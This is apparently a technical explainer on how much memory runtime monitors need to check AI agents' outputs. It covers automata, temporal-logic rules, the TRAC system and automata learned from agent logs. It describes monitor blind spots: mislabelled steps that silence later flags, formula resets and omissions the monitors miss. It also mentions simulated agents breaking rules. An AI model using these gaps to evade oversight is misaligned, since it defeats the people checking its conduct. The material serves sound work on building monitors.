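If a monitor must flag an agent once *k* types of event have all occurred, in any order, it has to record which types have occurred so far. Any two different sets of types differ in at least one type. A continuation with every type except that one completes the set that includes it but not the other, so the two sets need separate states. The monitor therefore needs 2^*k* states, one for each possible set. If the events count only in a fixed order, the monitor only has to track how far the sequence has progressed, which takes *k* + 1 states. For 20 types, this reduces the memory from 20 bits to five.

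*Determinizing Monitors for HML with Recursion* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2016) discusses the standard example of a pattern that needs far fewer states in a nondeterministic automaton than in a deterministic one. The stream consists of 0s and 1s, and the verdict after each symbol depends on whether the symbol *k* places from the end is a 1. A nondeterministic automaton guesses that a particular 1 is in that position and then counts *k* − 1 more symbols, so it needs *k* + 1 states. A deterministic automaton needs 2^*k* states, one for each possible record of the last *k* symbols. Two different records can't share a state, because adding the same symbols to both until a place where they differ is *k* from the end leads to different verdicts.

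This count assumes that the verdict can change with every symbol. If the monitor instead raises a final flag as soon as any 1 is *k* places back, only the first 1 matters, and *k* + 1 deterministic states are enough. But final verdicts do not always keep the count small. Aceto and colleagues study monitors that never withdraw a verdict, so they adapt the example by adding an end marker. The monitor decides when the marker arrives, which could be when an agent's session closes. The deterministic automaton then needs 2^*k* + 2 states and the nondeterministic one *k* + 2.

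### Exact memory for repeats

To flag any identifier that appears twice, such as the number of an invoice that an agent pays a second time, a monitor has to store which identifiers have already appeared. If one set of past identifiers contains an identifier that another lacks, that identifier is a separating continuation, since it is a repeat after the first set and new after the second. Each set therefore needs its own state, so *N* possible identifiers require 2^*N* states, plus a flagged state. For a million possible invoice numbers, the monitor needs 1,000,001 bits of memory, or about 125 kilobytes.

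Storing one bit per possible identifier wastes memory if the identifiers are long and the output contains few of them. There are 2^64 possible 64-bit identifiers, so a bit for each would take over two billion gigabytes. If the output contains at most 10,000 of them, a plain list takes 640,000 bits. An exact monitor must distinguish every possible set of up to 10,000 identifiers, which takes at least about 521,500 bits, so the plain list is close to the minimum.

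The monitor needs much less memory if the identifiers always arrive in increasing order. Any repeat then comes immediately after the original, so the monitor only has to store the latest identifier, which takes about 64 bits. The separating continuations from the general argument no longer apply, because an earlier number cannot return later, so a builder should use only continuations that can occur. A monitor that is allowed occasional errors can also detect repeats with much less memory.

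### When more states do not mean more memory

The deterministic version of a nondeterministic automaton with *n* states never needs more than *n* bits of memory. The usual conversion method, the *subset construction*, makes a new state for each set of original states that the possible paths could have reached. There are at most 2^*n* such sets, and the memory needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states.

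Ordinary text searches can cause this growth. Suppose a monitor must flag any "#" that comes exactly 20 characters after another "#". A nondeterministic automaton needs 22 states: one for waiting, 20 for counting and one for the flag. A deterministic automaton must record which of the last 20 characters were "#", because any of them could be the start of a match. This takes 2^20 states plus one for the flag, or 1,048,577 in total, which requires 21 bits of memory.

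The growth disappears if the rule says "at most 20 characters after" instead of "exactly 20". Only the most recent "#" then matters, so 22 deterministic states are enough, and they fit in five bits. The same growth can occur when software converts rules in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, to automata.

A builder can run the "exactly" rule in three ways:

| Method | Gap of 20 characters | Gap of 40 characters | Work per character |
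|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all deterministic states | 8.4 MB table | 17.6 TB table | One lookup |
| Deterministic states built when needed | At most one new state per character read | The same | One lookup, or more work for a new state |
| Simulation with one bit per nondeterministic state | 22 bits | 42 bits | A few operations on one machine word |

The table sizes assume two columns, one for "#" and one for all other characters. Each entry takes four bytes for the shorter gap and eight for the longer one.

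Building states only when needed works well if the monitor visits few of them. On text that never has two "#" characters within 20 characters of each other, it visits only 21 states. In the worst case, it builds 100,001 states for an output of 100,000 characters. The stored states depend on what the monitor has read, so strictly speaking they count towards its memory. But the verdicts don't depend on them, so the monitor can delete them if they take up too much room.

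The simulation is especially simple here because, for each character, the monitor only shifts the counting bits by one place and sets the first bit if the character is "#". In other automata, a state may lead to many others, and the monitor has to follow every active state at every step. Aceto and colleagues warn that tracking all the possible configurations of a nondeterministic monitor can slow the monitored system considerably, which is partly why they study deterministic versions.

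Sometimes the opposite pattern is easier to simulate. Even a nondeterministic automaton needs 2^*k* states to detect that all *k* event types have occurred, but *k* states are enough to detect that at least one is missing, because the automaton can guess at the start which type that will be. Swapping the verdicts of a deterministic monitor for one pattern gives a monitor for the other, so both need the same memory. The builder can simulate the smaller automaton with *k* bits and reverse its answer.

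The notation for a monitor can make the program larger still. Aceto and colleagues write monitors as nested expressions in which a branch can return to a loop around it but cannot jump to a different branch. In this notation, even a nondeterministic monitor for their end-marker example has size at least 3 · 2^(*k*−1). For *k* = 20 that is 1,572,864, compared with 22 states for the nondeterministic automaton. The size of a deterministic monitor in this notation grows doubly exponentially with *k*. The memory remains *k* + 1 bits because the pattern has not changed.

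### Searching for many phrases at once

A monitor often has to search for a list of phrases. Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published a method in 1975 that searches for all of them with a single automaton. For 10,000 phrases of 30 characters each, that automaton needs 19 bits to track its state. A separate automaton for each phrase would have 31 states and need five bits, so the full set would need 50,000 bits, and the monitor would have to update all 10,000 automata after every character.

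The automaton has one state for each distinct prefix of the phrases, including the empty prefix. Phrases that start with the same characters share states, so the states form a tree. After each character, the monitor is in the state for the longest prefix that matches the end of the text so far.

If the next character does not continue the current match, the end of the text may still be the beginning of another phrase. Each state therefore has a *link* to the longest shorter beginning with which its own text ends. The list "card", "care", "are" and "area" gives ten states:

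| Text matched so far | Link | Phrases to report |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | none | none |
| c | (empty) | none |
| ca | a | none |
| car | ar | none |
| card | (empty) | card |
| care | are | care, are |
| a | (empty) | none |
| ar | (empty) | none |
| are | (empty) | are |
| area | a | area |

The builder finds links for the shortest states first. States with one letter link to the empty state. To find the link of "care", the builder goes to its parent "car", follows the parent's link to "ar", and looks for a branch labelled "e". That branch leads to "are", so "care" links to "are". Without such a branch, the builder would follow the link of "ar" and look again, stopping at the empty state if necessary. Each state reports its own phrase, if it has one, and whatever its linked state reports, so "care" also reports "are".

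On the text "carea", the monitor goes through "c", "ca" and "car" to "care", where it reports "care" and "are". The state "care" has no branch for the final "a", so the monitor follows the link to "are", which has one. It then moves to "area" and reports it. It has found three overlapping phrases without rereading the text.

The monitor may follow several links after reading a single character, but the total number of links it follows never exceeds the number of characters it has read. This is because each link shortens the current match by at least one character, while each character read lengthens it by at most one.

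If the monitor must report which phrases have just ended, no deterministic automaton can do the same job with fewer states. Given any two states, let A be the one with the longer text, or either one if the texts are the same length. Some phrase begins with A's text, and the rest of that phrase is a separating continuation. It completes the phrase from A but not from the other state, whose text is either too short or different.

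A monitor that only has to raise one final flag may need fewer states. Both "care" and "area" contain "are", so the builder can drop them from the list. That leaves six states for the unfinished beginnings of "card" and "are", plus one flagged state, which reduces the memory from four bits to three.

The 10,000 phrases in the long list have 300,000 characters in total, so the automaton has at most 300,001 states, including the empty one, and fewer if any phrases share an opening. Storing the current state takes 19 bits, whereas storing just the last 29 characters of text would take 232 bits at one byte each.

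The program is much larger than the memory. A complete table has a row for each state and a column for each of the 256 possible bytes. At four bytes per entry, it takes 300,001 × 256 × 4 bytes, or about 307 MB. A builder can instead store only the tree and the links, recording each state's character, its first branch, the next branch from the same parent, and its link. At 13 bytes per state, this takes about 3.9 MB, plus a record of which phrases end where. This version is slower because the monitor may have to search through several branches and follow links.

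For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a complete table would take about 120 GB, so the monitor should read characters here.

The 19 bits are enough to report each phrase when it ends. If the monitor must also report at the end of the output which of the 10,000 phrases have occurred, it needs one more bit per phrase, which raises the memory to about 10,000 bits. The same is true of event types that can occur in any order, which also need one bit each.

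### Patterns whose memory grows with the output

Some patterns are not regular because they have infinitely many groups of prefixes, so any monitor for them with a fixed number of states makes a mistake on some stream. A monitor can still be right on all streams up to a given length *n*, but the builder has to find out how quickly the number of states it needs grows with *n*.

Richard Karp proved in *Some Bounds on the Storage Requirements of Sequential Machines and Turing Machines* (1967) that for every non-regular pattern, there are infinitely many lengths *n* at which any machine that is right on all inputs up to length *n* has more than *n*/2 + 1 states. Ganardi and colleagues give the bound as at least (*n* + 3)/2 states, which is equivalent because the number of states is a whole number. At these lengths, the machine needs more than log₂(*n*/2 + 1) bits of memory. If 1,000,000 is one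 of these lengths, that is at least 19 bits.

The deletion rule in which each approval covers one deletion and unused approvals accumulate meets Karp's bound exactly, which is 500,002 states for a run of up to a million events. The monitor can stop counting once 500,000 approvals are unused, because the rest of the run is too short to contain 500,001 deletions. It therefore needs 500,000 states for the counts from 0 to 499,999, one for "enough for the rest of the run" and one for the flag.

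Karp's theorem does not cover every output length. For example, a rule might require a flag only at positions 10, 10^10, 10^20 and so on. For outputs of up to a billion symbols, 12 states are enough, because the monitor can count to ten and then ignore the rest. The number of states needed jumps once outputs are long enough to reach the next position on the list. The theorem's bound also assumes that the monitor has to use its own states to track its position. If a separate clock tracked the position, this pattern would need only two states.

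The one-way machines in these results read their input once, as a monitor does. *One-Tape Turing Machine Variants and Language Recognition* (2015) credits Hartmanis, Stearns and Lewis with a similar result for these machines, that recognising any non-regular language takes at least logarithmic space. A pattern's memory requirement therefore either stays constant or reaches the order of log *n* for infinitely many output lengths *n*. It never has to grow faster than linearly, since the monitor can always store the whole output.

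Knowing a stream's maximum length in advance can greatly reduce the memory a monitor needs. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (2019) gives an example in which a stream contains a single marker, and the text just after it must repeat the opening of the stream. The length of the repeated part is the logarithm of the stream's total length. If the stream has at most a million symbols, the repeated part has at most 19, because log₂ 1,000,000 is just under 20. The monitor can store the first 19 symbols and ignore the rest until the marker arrives. In general, for streams of at most *n* symbols, the monitor uses on the order of log *n* bits.

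Without a maximum length, the monitor must remember everything before the marker, because the stream could always become long enough for any earlier symbol to matter. Every two different openings are therefore distinguishable, so after *n* binary symbols the monitor needs 2^*n* possible states, which take *n* bits to store. A million symbols require a million bits, compared with a few dozen when the builder limits the length to a million. The paper adds that replacing the logarithm with a slower-growing function makes the gap as large as one likes.

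The lower bound is also weaker for a machine that can move back and forth over its input. *One-Tape Turing Machine Variants and Language Recognition* gives a minimum for such machines that grows like log log *n*. A monitor that rereads a stored transcript is such a machine, but storing the transcript takes far more memory than the few bits that rereading might save.

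## Monitoring rules about the order of events

A builder usually starts with a rule in words. One way to turn it into a monitor is to write it as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, and have software translate the formula. The rule that no deletion may come before an approval takes one line in LTL. But a short formula can need a very large monitor, and this isn't always obvious from the formula.

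### Two rules in temporal logic

An LTL formula starts from propositions, which are labels that are true or false at each step, such as "invoice", "payment" and "shipment". It combines them with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and with operators that refer to later steps:

| Operator | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| next *p* | *p* is true at the following step |
| always *p* | *p* is true at this step and all later ones |
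| eventually *p* | *p* is true at this step or some later one |
| *p* until *q* | *q* is true at this step or a later one, and *p* is true at every step before that |
| *p* unless *q* | "*p* until *q*" is true, or *p* stays true forever |

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* gives the example of a company that wants every valid invoice to be paid eventually, which is written as *always (if invoice, then eventually payment)*. Another example forbids an agent from shipping a product before payment, which is written as *(not shipment) unless payment*. If the formula used "until" instead of "unless", a customer who never pays and never receives anything would break the rule.

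The invoice formula does not match each payment to its invoice, so one payment settles all earlier invoices. To match them, the builder needs a copy of the formula for each invoice number, and the monitor needs one bit for each copy.

Once an agent has shipped an unpaid order, it has violated the shipment rule, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. A rule that a finite output can violate in this way is called a *safety* rule. The invoice rule is a *liveness* rule. No finite output can violate it, because the payment could always come later.

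Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart defined the three usual verdicts exactly. A rule is *violated* if every possible continuation breaks it, *satisfied* if every continuation keeps it, and *undecided* otherwise. The shipment rule is undecided until the first payment or shipment settles it. The invoice rule is undecided forever, since a new invoice can always arrive and remain unpaid. Its smallest monitor has one state and no memory, and is useless because it always gives the same verdict.

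One remedy is to add a deadline. If a payment must follow each invoice within 30 events, a finite output can violate the rule. The monitor stores how many events have passed since the oldest unpaid invoice. It needs 32 states, which fit in five bits: 30 for counts of 0 to 29, one for no unpaid invoices, and one for a flagged violation.

The other remedy is to treat the output as finite. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts, in which a rule is satisfied or violated, either permanently or currently. A current verdict is the one that would stand if the run stopped now. The rule is currently violated while an invoice is outstanding, and currently satisfied after a payment. The monitor needs one bit of memory, and an operator can act on its verdict when the agent's session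 closes.

### Translating a formula into an automaton

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's construction starts with two nondeterministic automata, one for the infinite runs that keep the rule and one for those that break it. It removes the states from which each automaton can accept no infinite run, then makes both automata deterministic and runs them side by side. If the automaton for keeping the rule has no states left after some event, the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for breaking it has none left, the verdict is "satisfied". For outputs that end, *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) avoids infinite runs and translates the rule's formula directly into an ordinary nondeterministic automaton.

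A formula of length *n* can give a nondeterministic automaton with about 2^*n* states, and the subset construction can turn this into a deterministic automaton with about 2^(2^*n*) states. Storing the deterministic automaton's current state can therefore take about 2^*n* bits of memory.

Some rules need that much memory. Suppose each event carries *n* yes/no labels and exactly one event in the run is an audit. The rule requires some earlier event to have the same combination of labels as the audit. The formula can compare the labels one at a time, so it needs only a few symbols per label. But the monitor needs one bit for each of the 2^*n* combinations to record which have occurred, just as a monitor for repeated identifiers needs one bit for each possible identifier. For 20 labels, that is 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 kilobytes.

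Other rules need much less memory than a general translation. In *Monitor Circuits for LTL with Bounded and Unbounded Future*, Finkbeiner and Kuhtz build monitors as electronic circuits, in which each flip-flop stores one bit. With earlier methods, the number of flip-flops could grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Their example is a cache that must report a hit whenever the current input has appeared in the last 100 steps. For 32-bit inputs, a buffer of the last 100 inputs takes 3,200 bits, while a table of all its possible contents would have 2^3,200 rows.

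Finkbeiner and Kuhtz therefore calculate a *horizon* for each part of a formula, which is the number of later steps that can affect whether that part is true. "Next *p*" has a horizon of one, and "eventually *p*" has an infinite one. Their circuit stores recent inputs in a buffer and, after a delay, uses them to evaluate every part with a finite horizon. Only the parts with infinite horizons go through the resource-intensive translation, and Finkbeiner and Kuhtz argue that these parts are usually small. They also describe an older precaution from the hardware industry. The PSL standard recommends monitoring only a restricted set of formulas, which limits the use of "or" and keeps the number of bits proportional to the size of the formula.

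### Rules that look back

Builders can often avoid the translation by writing the rule about the past. The shipment rule is equivalent to *always (if shipment, then once payment)*, where "once *p*" is true if *p* is true now or was true at an earlier step. The monitor can check this rule with one stored bit, because "once payment" is true now if there is a payment now or it was true at the previous step.

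The operator "*p* since *q*" works the same way. It is true if *q* is true now, or if *p* is true now and "*p* since *q*" was true one step ago. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu built monitors on this principle. After each event, the monitor evaluates the parts of the formula from the inside out, using the new labels and the results stored from the previous step. It needs at most about one bit of memory per part, so a past-time formula with 50 parts needs at most about 50 bits for an output of any length.

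Monitoring the audit rule for 20 labels takes over a million bits of memory, whether the builder writes it as a past-time or a future-time formula. Since a past-time formula needs only about one bit per part, any past-time formula for this rule must have about a million parts. Its length reflects the memory required, whereas the future-time formula is short despite requiring just as much memory.

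### Rewriting the formula after each event

A monitor can also work on the formula directly. *Progression* replaces the formula after each event with the part that still has to hold for the rest of the run. It replaces each proposition with "true" or "false" according to the current labels, and it unfolds the operators one step at a time:

- "always *p*" becomes what remains of *p*, and "always *p*";
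- "eventually *p*" becomes what remains of *p*, or "eventually *p*";
- "*p* unless *q*" becomes what remains of *q*, or else what remains of *p* together with "*p* unless *q*".

The table follows both rules through five events. S stands for the full shipment rule and I for the full invoice rule.

| Event | Remainder of the shipment rule | Remainder of the invoice rule | Invoice rule if the run ended here |
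|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | S | eventually payment, and I | violated |
| query | S | eventually payment, and I | violated |
| payment | true | I | satisfied |
| shipment | true | I | satisfied |
| invoice | true | eventually payment, and I | violated |

At the first event, "payment" is false and "not shipment" is true, so the shipment rule becomes "false, or (true and S)", which simplifies to S. If the agent had shipped at the second event, the result would have been "false, or (false and S)", which is false. A remainder of "true" or "false" is the final verdict because no later event changes it.

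The remainder is the monitor's state. The shipment rule has three possible remainders, which correspond to the three states of its smallest automaton. Memory stays bounded only if the program simplifies remainders thoroughly. Each new unpaid invoice adds another "eventually payment" to the invoice rule's remainder, so a program that doesn't remove duplicates would hold 1,000 copies after 1,000 unpaid invoices, although the rule needs only one bit of memory.

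Progression can also overlook a violation that has become unavoidable. Suppose one rule requires every approved order to ship eventually and another forbids shipping after a cancellation. If an order is approved and then cancelled, the remainder contains both "eventually shipment" and "always not shipment". No run can satisfy both, but neither part simplifies to "false", so the monitor reports "undecided" unless the agent ships. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* acknowledges this limitation and cites an earlier judgement that such cases rarely occur in real specifications. That judgement seems less certain when different departments write the rules and one monitor enforces them together.

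Winkler and colleagues determine whether a verdict is permanent with a satisfiability check, which tests whether any continuation could make the remainder true. After each event, their monitor works out two remainders, one as if the run had just ended and one as if it will continue. The remainder for an ended run gives the current verdict. If the verdict is "violated", the monitor checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rule, and if none could, the violation is permanent. If the verdict is "satisfied", the monitor checks whether any continuation could break the rule, and if none could, the rule is permanently satisfied.

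This method does no work in advance and examines only the remainders that occur in the actual run. In tests that included real logs of business processes, it handled 18% more cases than the automaton method, which ran out of time on large formulas. When both finished, the automaton was about twice as fast. The two methods run in parallel handled about 30% more cases than the automaton alone.

Progression has a larger advantage for rules with arithmetic. One of Winkler and colleagues' examples requires a number to rise at every step and to equal 2 at some point. After 0 and then 3, the rule can no longer be satisfied, because the number can't come back down. An automaton that treats "the number rose" and "the number is 2" as unrelated labels reports only that the rule is currently violated, not that the violation is permanent. The known fix is to analyse how the values can develop, but this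 may never finish. No method can monitor all arithmetic rules of this kind, but progression was faster than the automaton method and handled more of the test cases.

### TRAC: a language model labels, a formula decides

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* introduces TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). When no log supplies labels such as "payment", TRAC uses a *labeller*, which can be a language model, to decide which propositions are true at each step. Progression then updates the formula and gives one of the three verdicts. TRAC also records every step at which the formula changed, so that a person can see how a violation came about.

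The paper compares TRAC with language models that judge a complete log themselves. The logs came from agents in three simulated environments, where the agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them:

| Environment | Task | Number of rules | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages by truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | 4 | Take the knife only if you will cut something within four steps |
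| ScienceWorld | Measure a temperature | 5 | Measure substance B before putting it in a box |

The judges worked under three conditions. In the first, they received the log and the rules in plain English. The second added examples of compliance and violation, and the third also added the correct labels for every step. Their score over the 40 runs was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations found.

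TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model as its labeller, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. The paper shows these scores in charts but doesn't give exact values. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising them. The models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may do better.

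The correct answers in this comparison came from TRAC itself, running with perfect labels. That is reasonable if the formulas capture the English rules, but this version of TRAC resets to the original formula after any final verdict. Twelve of the 27 truck rules allow an agent to load a certain package at most once. If the "load" label is true only at the moment of loading, the second load violates the rule and triggers a reset, so the third counts as a first load. A judge that follows the English rule and flags the third load would lose points. The effect on the scores is probably small, because few agents are likely to load the same package three times.

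The monitor also resets the formula after a verdict of "satisfied", which can cause false alarms. Under the shipment rule, a payment satisfies the formula, and the reset then restores the original formula, so the next shipment looks unpaid. The builder can avoid this with a label that means "payment has been made" and stays true, but then the labeller has to keep a record of the payment.

Another version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. It samples possible continuations three steps ahead, and if a violation looks likely, it can choose among five new samples, add the rule at risk to the prompt, or hand the step to a copy of the model told only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. This result is limited because a builder has to find out which method works in each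 case.

### Where language-model judges lose track

To find out why judges fail, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* tested them on artificial logs in which every event was trivial to recognise, such as a red oval with the number 19 beside a deer. The judge had to decide whether the whole log satisfied a rule, and half of the logs did. The simple rule required event A and, at some later step, event B. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 possible sequences, all ending in the same event.

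The first series of tests varied the distance between A and B from one step to 1,000. On the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a distance of about ten and fell to near-random guessing, while the strongest models remained accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models lost accuracy too. A finite automaton needs three states to check the simple rule at any distance. About 32 bits are enough for the complex rule, one for each event in the tree and one for the final event.

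The logs grew longer along with the distance, so these results don't separate the effect of distance from that of length.

When judges checked up to 20 rules at once, accuracy fell as rules were added, for smaller models on simple rules and for the strongest models on complex ones. For the complex rules, the distance between events also changed with the number of rules (about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five, 91 with ten and 40 with 20), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding rules. The remaining series put several objects into each step, so most of the text was irrelevant to the rule. Smaller models declined on the simple rule, and the strongest ones only on the complex rule. More precise wording, or adding the LTL formula to the prompt, did not reliably help.

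The judges had no tools. A model that wrote and ran a short program on these logs would probably avoid most of the errors, and the paper lists code-based monitors as future work.

### What a wrong label does

TRAC guarantees that its final verdicts are correct only if the labeller is perfect. In the tests, labelling accuracy was 98–99% in ScienceWorld, 87–99% in TextWorld and 77–79% in IPC-Trucks.

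Even if the automaton is correct, one wrong label can cause a lasting error. Suppose a run contains no payment, but the labeller has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting one at each step. The probability of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The first false report moves the shipment monitor to "satisfied", after which the monitor flags no unpaid shipments.

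Labelling errors affect rules with a short horizon only briefly. One ScienceWorld rule requires the agent to look around immediately after entering a room. If the labeller misses an entry, the monitor may miss that one violation, but the error has no effect two steps later. Builders should therefore identify the transitions that the monitor can't undo and use the most reliable labels for them, such as a confirmation from the payment system.

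A larger labeller may not help. In IPC-Trucks, all six models, ranging from one with seven billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, were within two percentage points of each other. The labeller is prompted to decide whether an action satisfies a proposition, but several of the rules depend on which areas of the truck are free, and the action "load package 3 into area a1" doesn't show whether a1 was empty. This may explain why the strongest models did no better.

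A labeller that does keep track of such facts needs memory, which counts as part of the monitor's memory. In TRAC's general definition, the labeller may read the whole history, so the system has no fixed memory bound, however small the automaton is. The builder can restore the bound by limiting the labeller to the current action and moving the rest into the formula. The last loading or unloading in an area determines whether it is free, so tracking four areas takes four bits, and the labeller needs no memory.

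TRAC's record of changes also grows, since every new invoice or payment can add an entry. The verdicts do not depend on it, so the monitor can write it to a file and never read it again.

### Automata learned from logs

Written rules cover only what somebody thought to forbid. *Automata from Agent Traces* instead derives an automaton from recorded runs. It turns each message into an *activity*, such as the name of the tool called, and arranges the sequences of activities in a tree, in which runs share a path until their activities differ. It then merges all points reached by the same activity into one state. Finally, it drops any transition that occurred only once, unless that transition is the only way out of its state.

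In a run like *user, search, edit, search, execute*, the two searches become one state, with a loop through "edit". The finished automaton has one state per activity plus a start state. The twelve public datasets have 6 to 42 activities, so the automata have 7 to 43 states, and the current state fits in three to six bits. Building an automaton took at most 110 milliseconds on the four datasets with published timings.

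The automaton's small size comes from its design, so it is not evidence that agents behave simply. For the coding agent SWE-agent, the researchers grouped 175 commands into seven categories before building the automaton. A finer grouping would have produced more states.

Each state records only the most recent activity, so the automaton can check only which activities directly follow each other. For example, it is in the same state after *payment, query* as after *query* alone, so it can't detect whether a shipment that comes next has been paid for. The paper claims that runs with the same activities in a different order end in different states, but under its own construction they end in the same state whenever their last activity is the same.

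This makes the automaton sensitive to scrambled runs but much less sensitive to omissions, such as a skipped approval. It rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose activities the researchers had shuffled. When they deleted a single activity, it rejected between 61% and 98% of runs, depending on the dataset. The automaton also learns from both failed and successful runs, so it describes what agents do, and a common violation becomes a normal transition.

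The paper's best AUROC for predicting failure is 0.941. AUROC is the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failing run above a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Checking whether a run fits the automaton also gave about 0.5. The 0.941 came from a separate classifier, which received statistics for each state, such as the number of visits, message lengths and error rates, along with five measures of how surprising the run's transitions were.

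| Dataset | States | AUROC of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, telecom | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench (agent safety) | 15 | 0.894 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 0.799 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27 | 0.774 |

Only ATBench has labels for safety. In the other datasets, failure means that the agent didn't complete its task.

The classifier needs far more memory than the automaton, but the amount is still small and fixed. It stores four 32-bit numbers for each of 43 states and five more for the surprise measures, a total of 5,664 bits, or about 700 bytes. One of the surprise measures compares the first half of a run with the second, so a monitor can't calculate it exactly before the run ends.

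It is also unclear how much the automaton itself contributes. On SWE-agent, the classifier reached 0.799, compared with 0.720 with simple statistics of the run. Against a fuller set of sequence statistics, the gap shrank to two percentage points (0.813 compared with 0.793). Basing the surprise measures on two earlier activities instead of one lowered the average AUROC by 0.021, so a longer memory of this kind did not help on these datasets.

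The paper's live monitor for SWE-agent, which uses only the rate of cycles and the number of different states visited, flagged runs 32% of the way through on average and reached an F1 of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed. The monitor's alarms were correct 85.9% of the time, barely above that failure rate. Ranking runs by the automaton's statistics a quarter of the way through did somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.66).

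A builder can run a learned automaton alongside monitors for written rules. The largest automaton has 43 states and the shipment monitor has three, so together they have 129 possible states, and storing the current one takes eight bits. The shipment monitor records the payment, and the learned automaton can flag a transition that never appeared in the logs.

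## Saving memory by allowing errors: recent windows, copied text and nesting

If an exact monitor needs more memory than is available, a smaller one may still be useful, provided its errors are small or rare. Henzinger and Saraç want this trade-off between precision and resources to be a central criterion in monitor design. Their monitors estimate a number, such as a server's longest response time, and their framework ranks monitors that err in the same direction. Of two monitors that never overestimate, one is *more precise* if its long-run estimate is at least as high as the other's on every stream and higher on at least one.

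An exact monitor for the longest response time needs two counters, one for the record so far and one for the events since the open request. When the current count reaches the record, the monitor continues counting in the record counter and resets the other.

Just as each additional state lets a finite-state monitor count one step higher, each additional counter can make the estimates more precise. Suppose a server handles two kinds of request, A and B, which can be open at the same time:

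| Counters | Longest response time for A | Longest response time for B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact | Exact |
| 3 | Exact | Sometimes too low, because the monitor ignores B while A is open |
| 2 | One shared estimate, never too high | The same estimate |

With two counters, the monitor raises the shared estimate only after reading a long enough response of each kind. Knowledge about the stream can also save memory. For example, if the server never has two requests open at once, three counters give exact answers for both kinds.

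Henzinger and Saraç also prove that for some quantities no number of counters is enough, but adding a counter always allows a better estimate. In their example, the monitor reads a stream of numbers in which 1 must always have occurred at least as often as 2, 2 at least as often as 3, and so on without end. It has to report when the stream first breaks this rule, and each comparison needs its own counter.

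The ranking doesn't measure how much better one monitor is than another, since a single stream is enough to put it ahead. It also leaves many pairs unranked, such as a monitor that detects only events *a* and *b* paired with one that detects only *b* and *c*. A builder needs to know how large the errors are and how often they occur, which is known for some common patterns.

### Recent windows

Many rules concern only recent events. For example, a monitor might have to flag an agent if more than 100 of its last 10,000 tool calls failed. The last *n* symbols of a stream form a *sliding window*. The main difficulty is accounting for the symbol about to leave the window, because the monitor can't look back at it and so must have stored it.

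The simplest hard case is a monitor that reports whether the oldest call in the window failed. It needs *n* bits, because its task is the earlier problem of deciding whether the symbol *k* places back was a 1, with *k* = *n*.

Ganardi, Hucke and colleagues (2025), in *Regular Languages in the Sliding Window Model*, prove that the memory for a regular pattern grows with the window in one of only three ways:

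| Memory | What the pattern concerns | Example | Memory for *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | A fixed number of the latest symbols | The latest call failed | 1 bit |
| Order of log *n* | Whether some regular event happened recently | The window contains an approval | 14 bits |
| Order of *n* | Anything else | The oldest call in the window failed | 10,000 bits |

To check for a recent approval, the monitor stores how many events ago the latest one arrived. It sets this number to 1 at each approval, adds 1 at any other event, and replaces the number with "none" once it exceeds *n*. For *n* = 10,000, there are 10,001 possible values. Combining such patterns with "and", "or" and "not" keeps the memory at O(log *n*).

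No regular pattern falls between these classes, but some patterns that require a stack do. Ganardi and colleagues cite context-free patterns for which the required memory grows like the square root or the cube root of *n*.

The classification holds the pattern fixed while the window grows, so it can leave out a large constant factor. To detect at least three failures in the window, the monitor can store when the latest three occurred, which takes 42 bits. For 1,000 failures, the same method takes 14,000 bits, more than the window itself. Patterns with small automata can also need a lot of memory. Ganardi and colleagues cite a family of patterns that an automaton with *k* + 3 states can recognize, but that take at least (2^*k* − 1)(log *n* − *k*) bits to monitor over a window. With eight states and a window of 10,000, that is about 257 bits, compared with three bits for the same automaton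 reading the whole stream.

A window of "the last hour" contains a varying number of events, which makes even easy patterns harder to monitor. To report whether the latest call failed, the monitor must also detect when the window becomes empty, so it needs on the order of log *n* bits, where *n* is the largest number of events the window ever contains.

Letting the monitor make random choices saves surprisingly little memory. Ganardi and colleagues allow it to be wrong at any given moment with a probability of one third. Patterns that needed linear memory still need it, and only some of those that needed logarithmic memory drop to the order of log log *n*. One such pattern is that the latest approval came exactly *n* events ago. On outputs of limited length, the monitor can check this by counting modulo a small prime chosen at random, because two different counts rarely leave the same remainder.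 But an exact counter for 10,000 events takes only 14 bits, so there is almost no memory to save. If the monitor may err in only one direction, with false alarms but no misses or the reverse, the three memory classes stay the same.

This guarantee covers each moment separately, so a long run will probably contain errors. Ganardi and colleagues report that any monitor likely to make no errors during the whole run can be replaced by a deterministic one with the same memory. The proof uses streams whose length is doubly exponential in *n*, so it doesn't rule out savings on outputs of realistic length.

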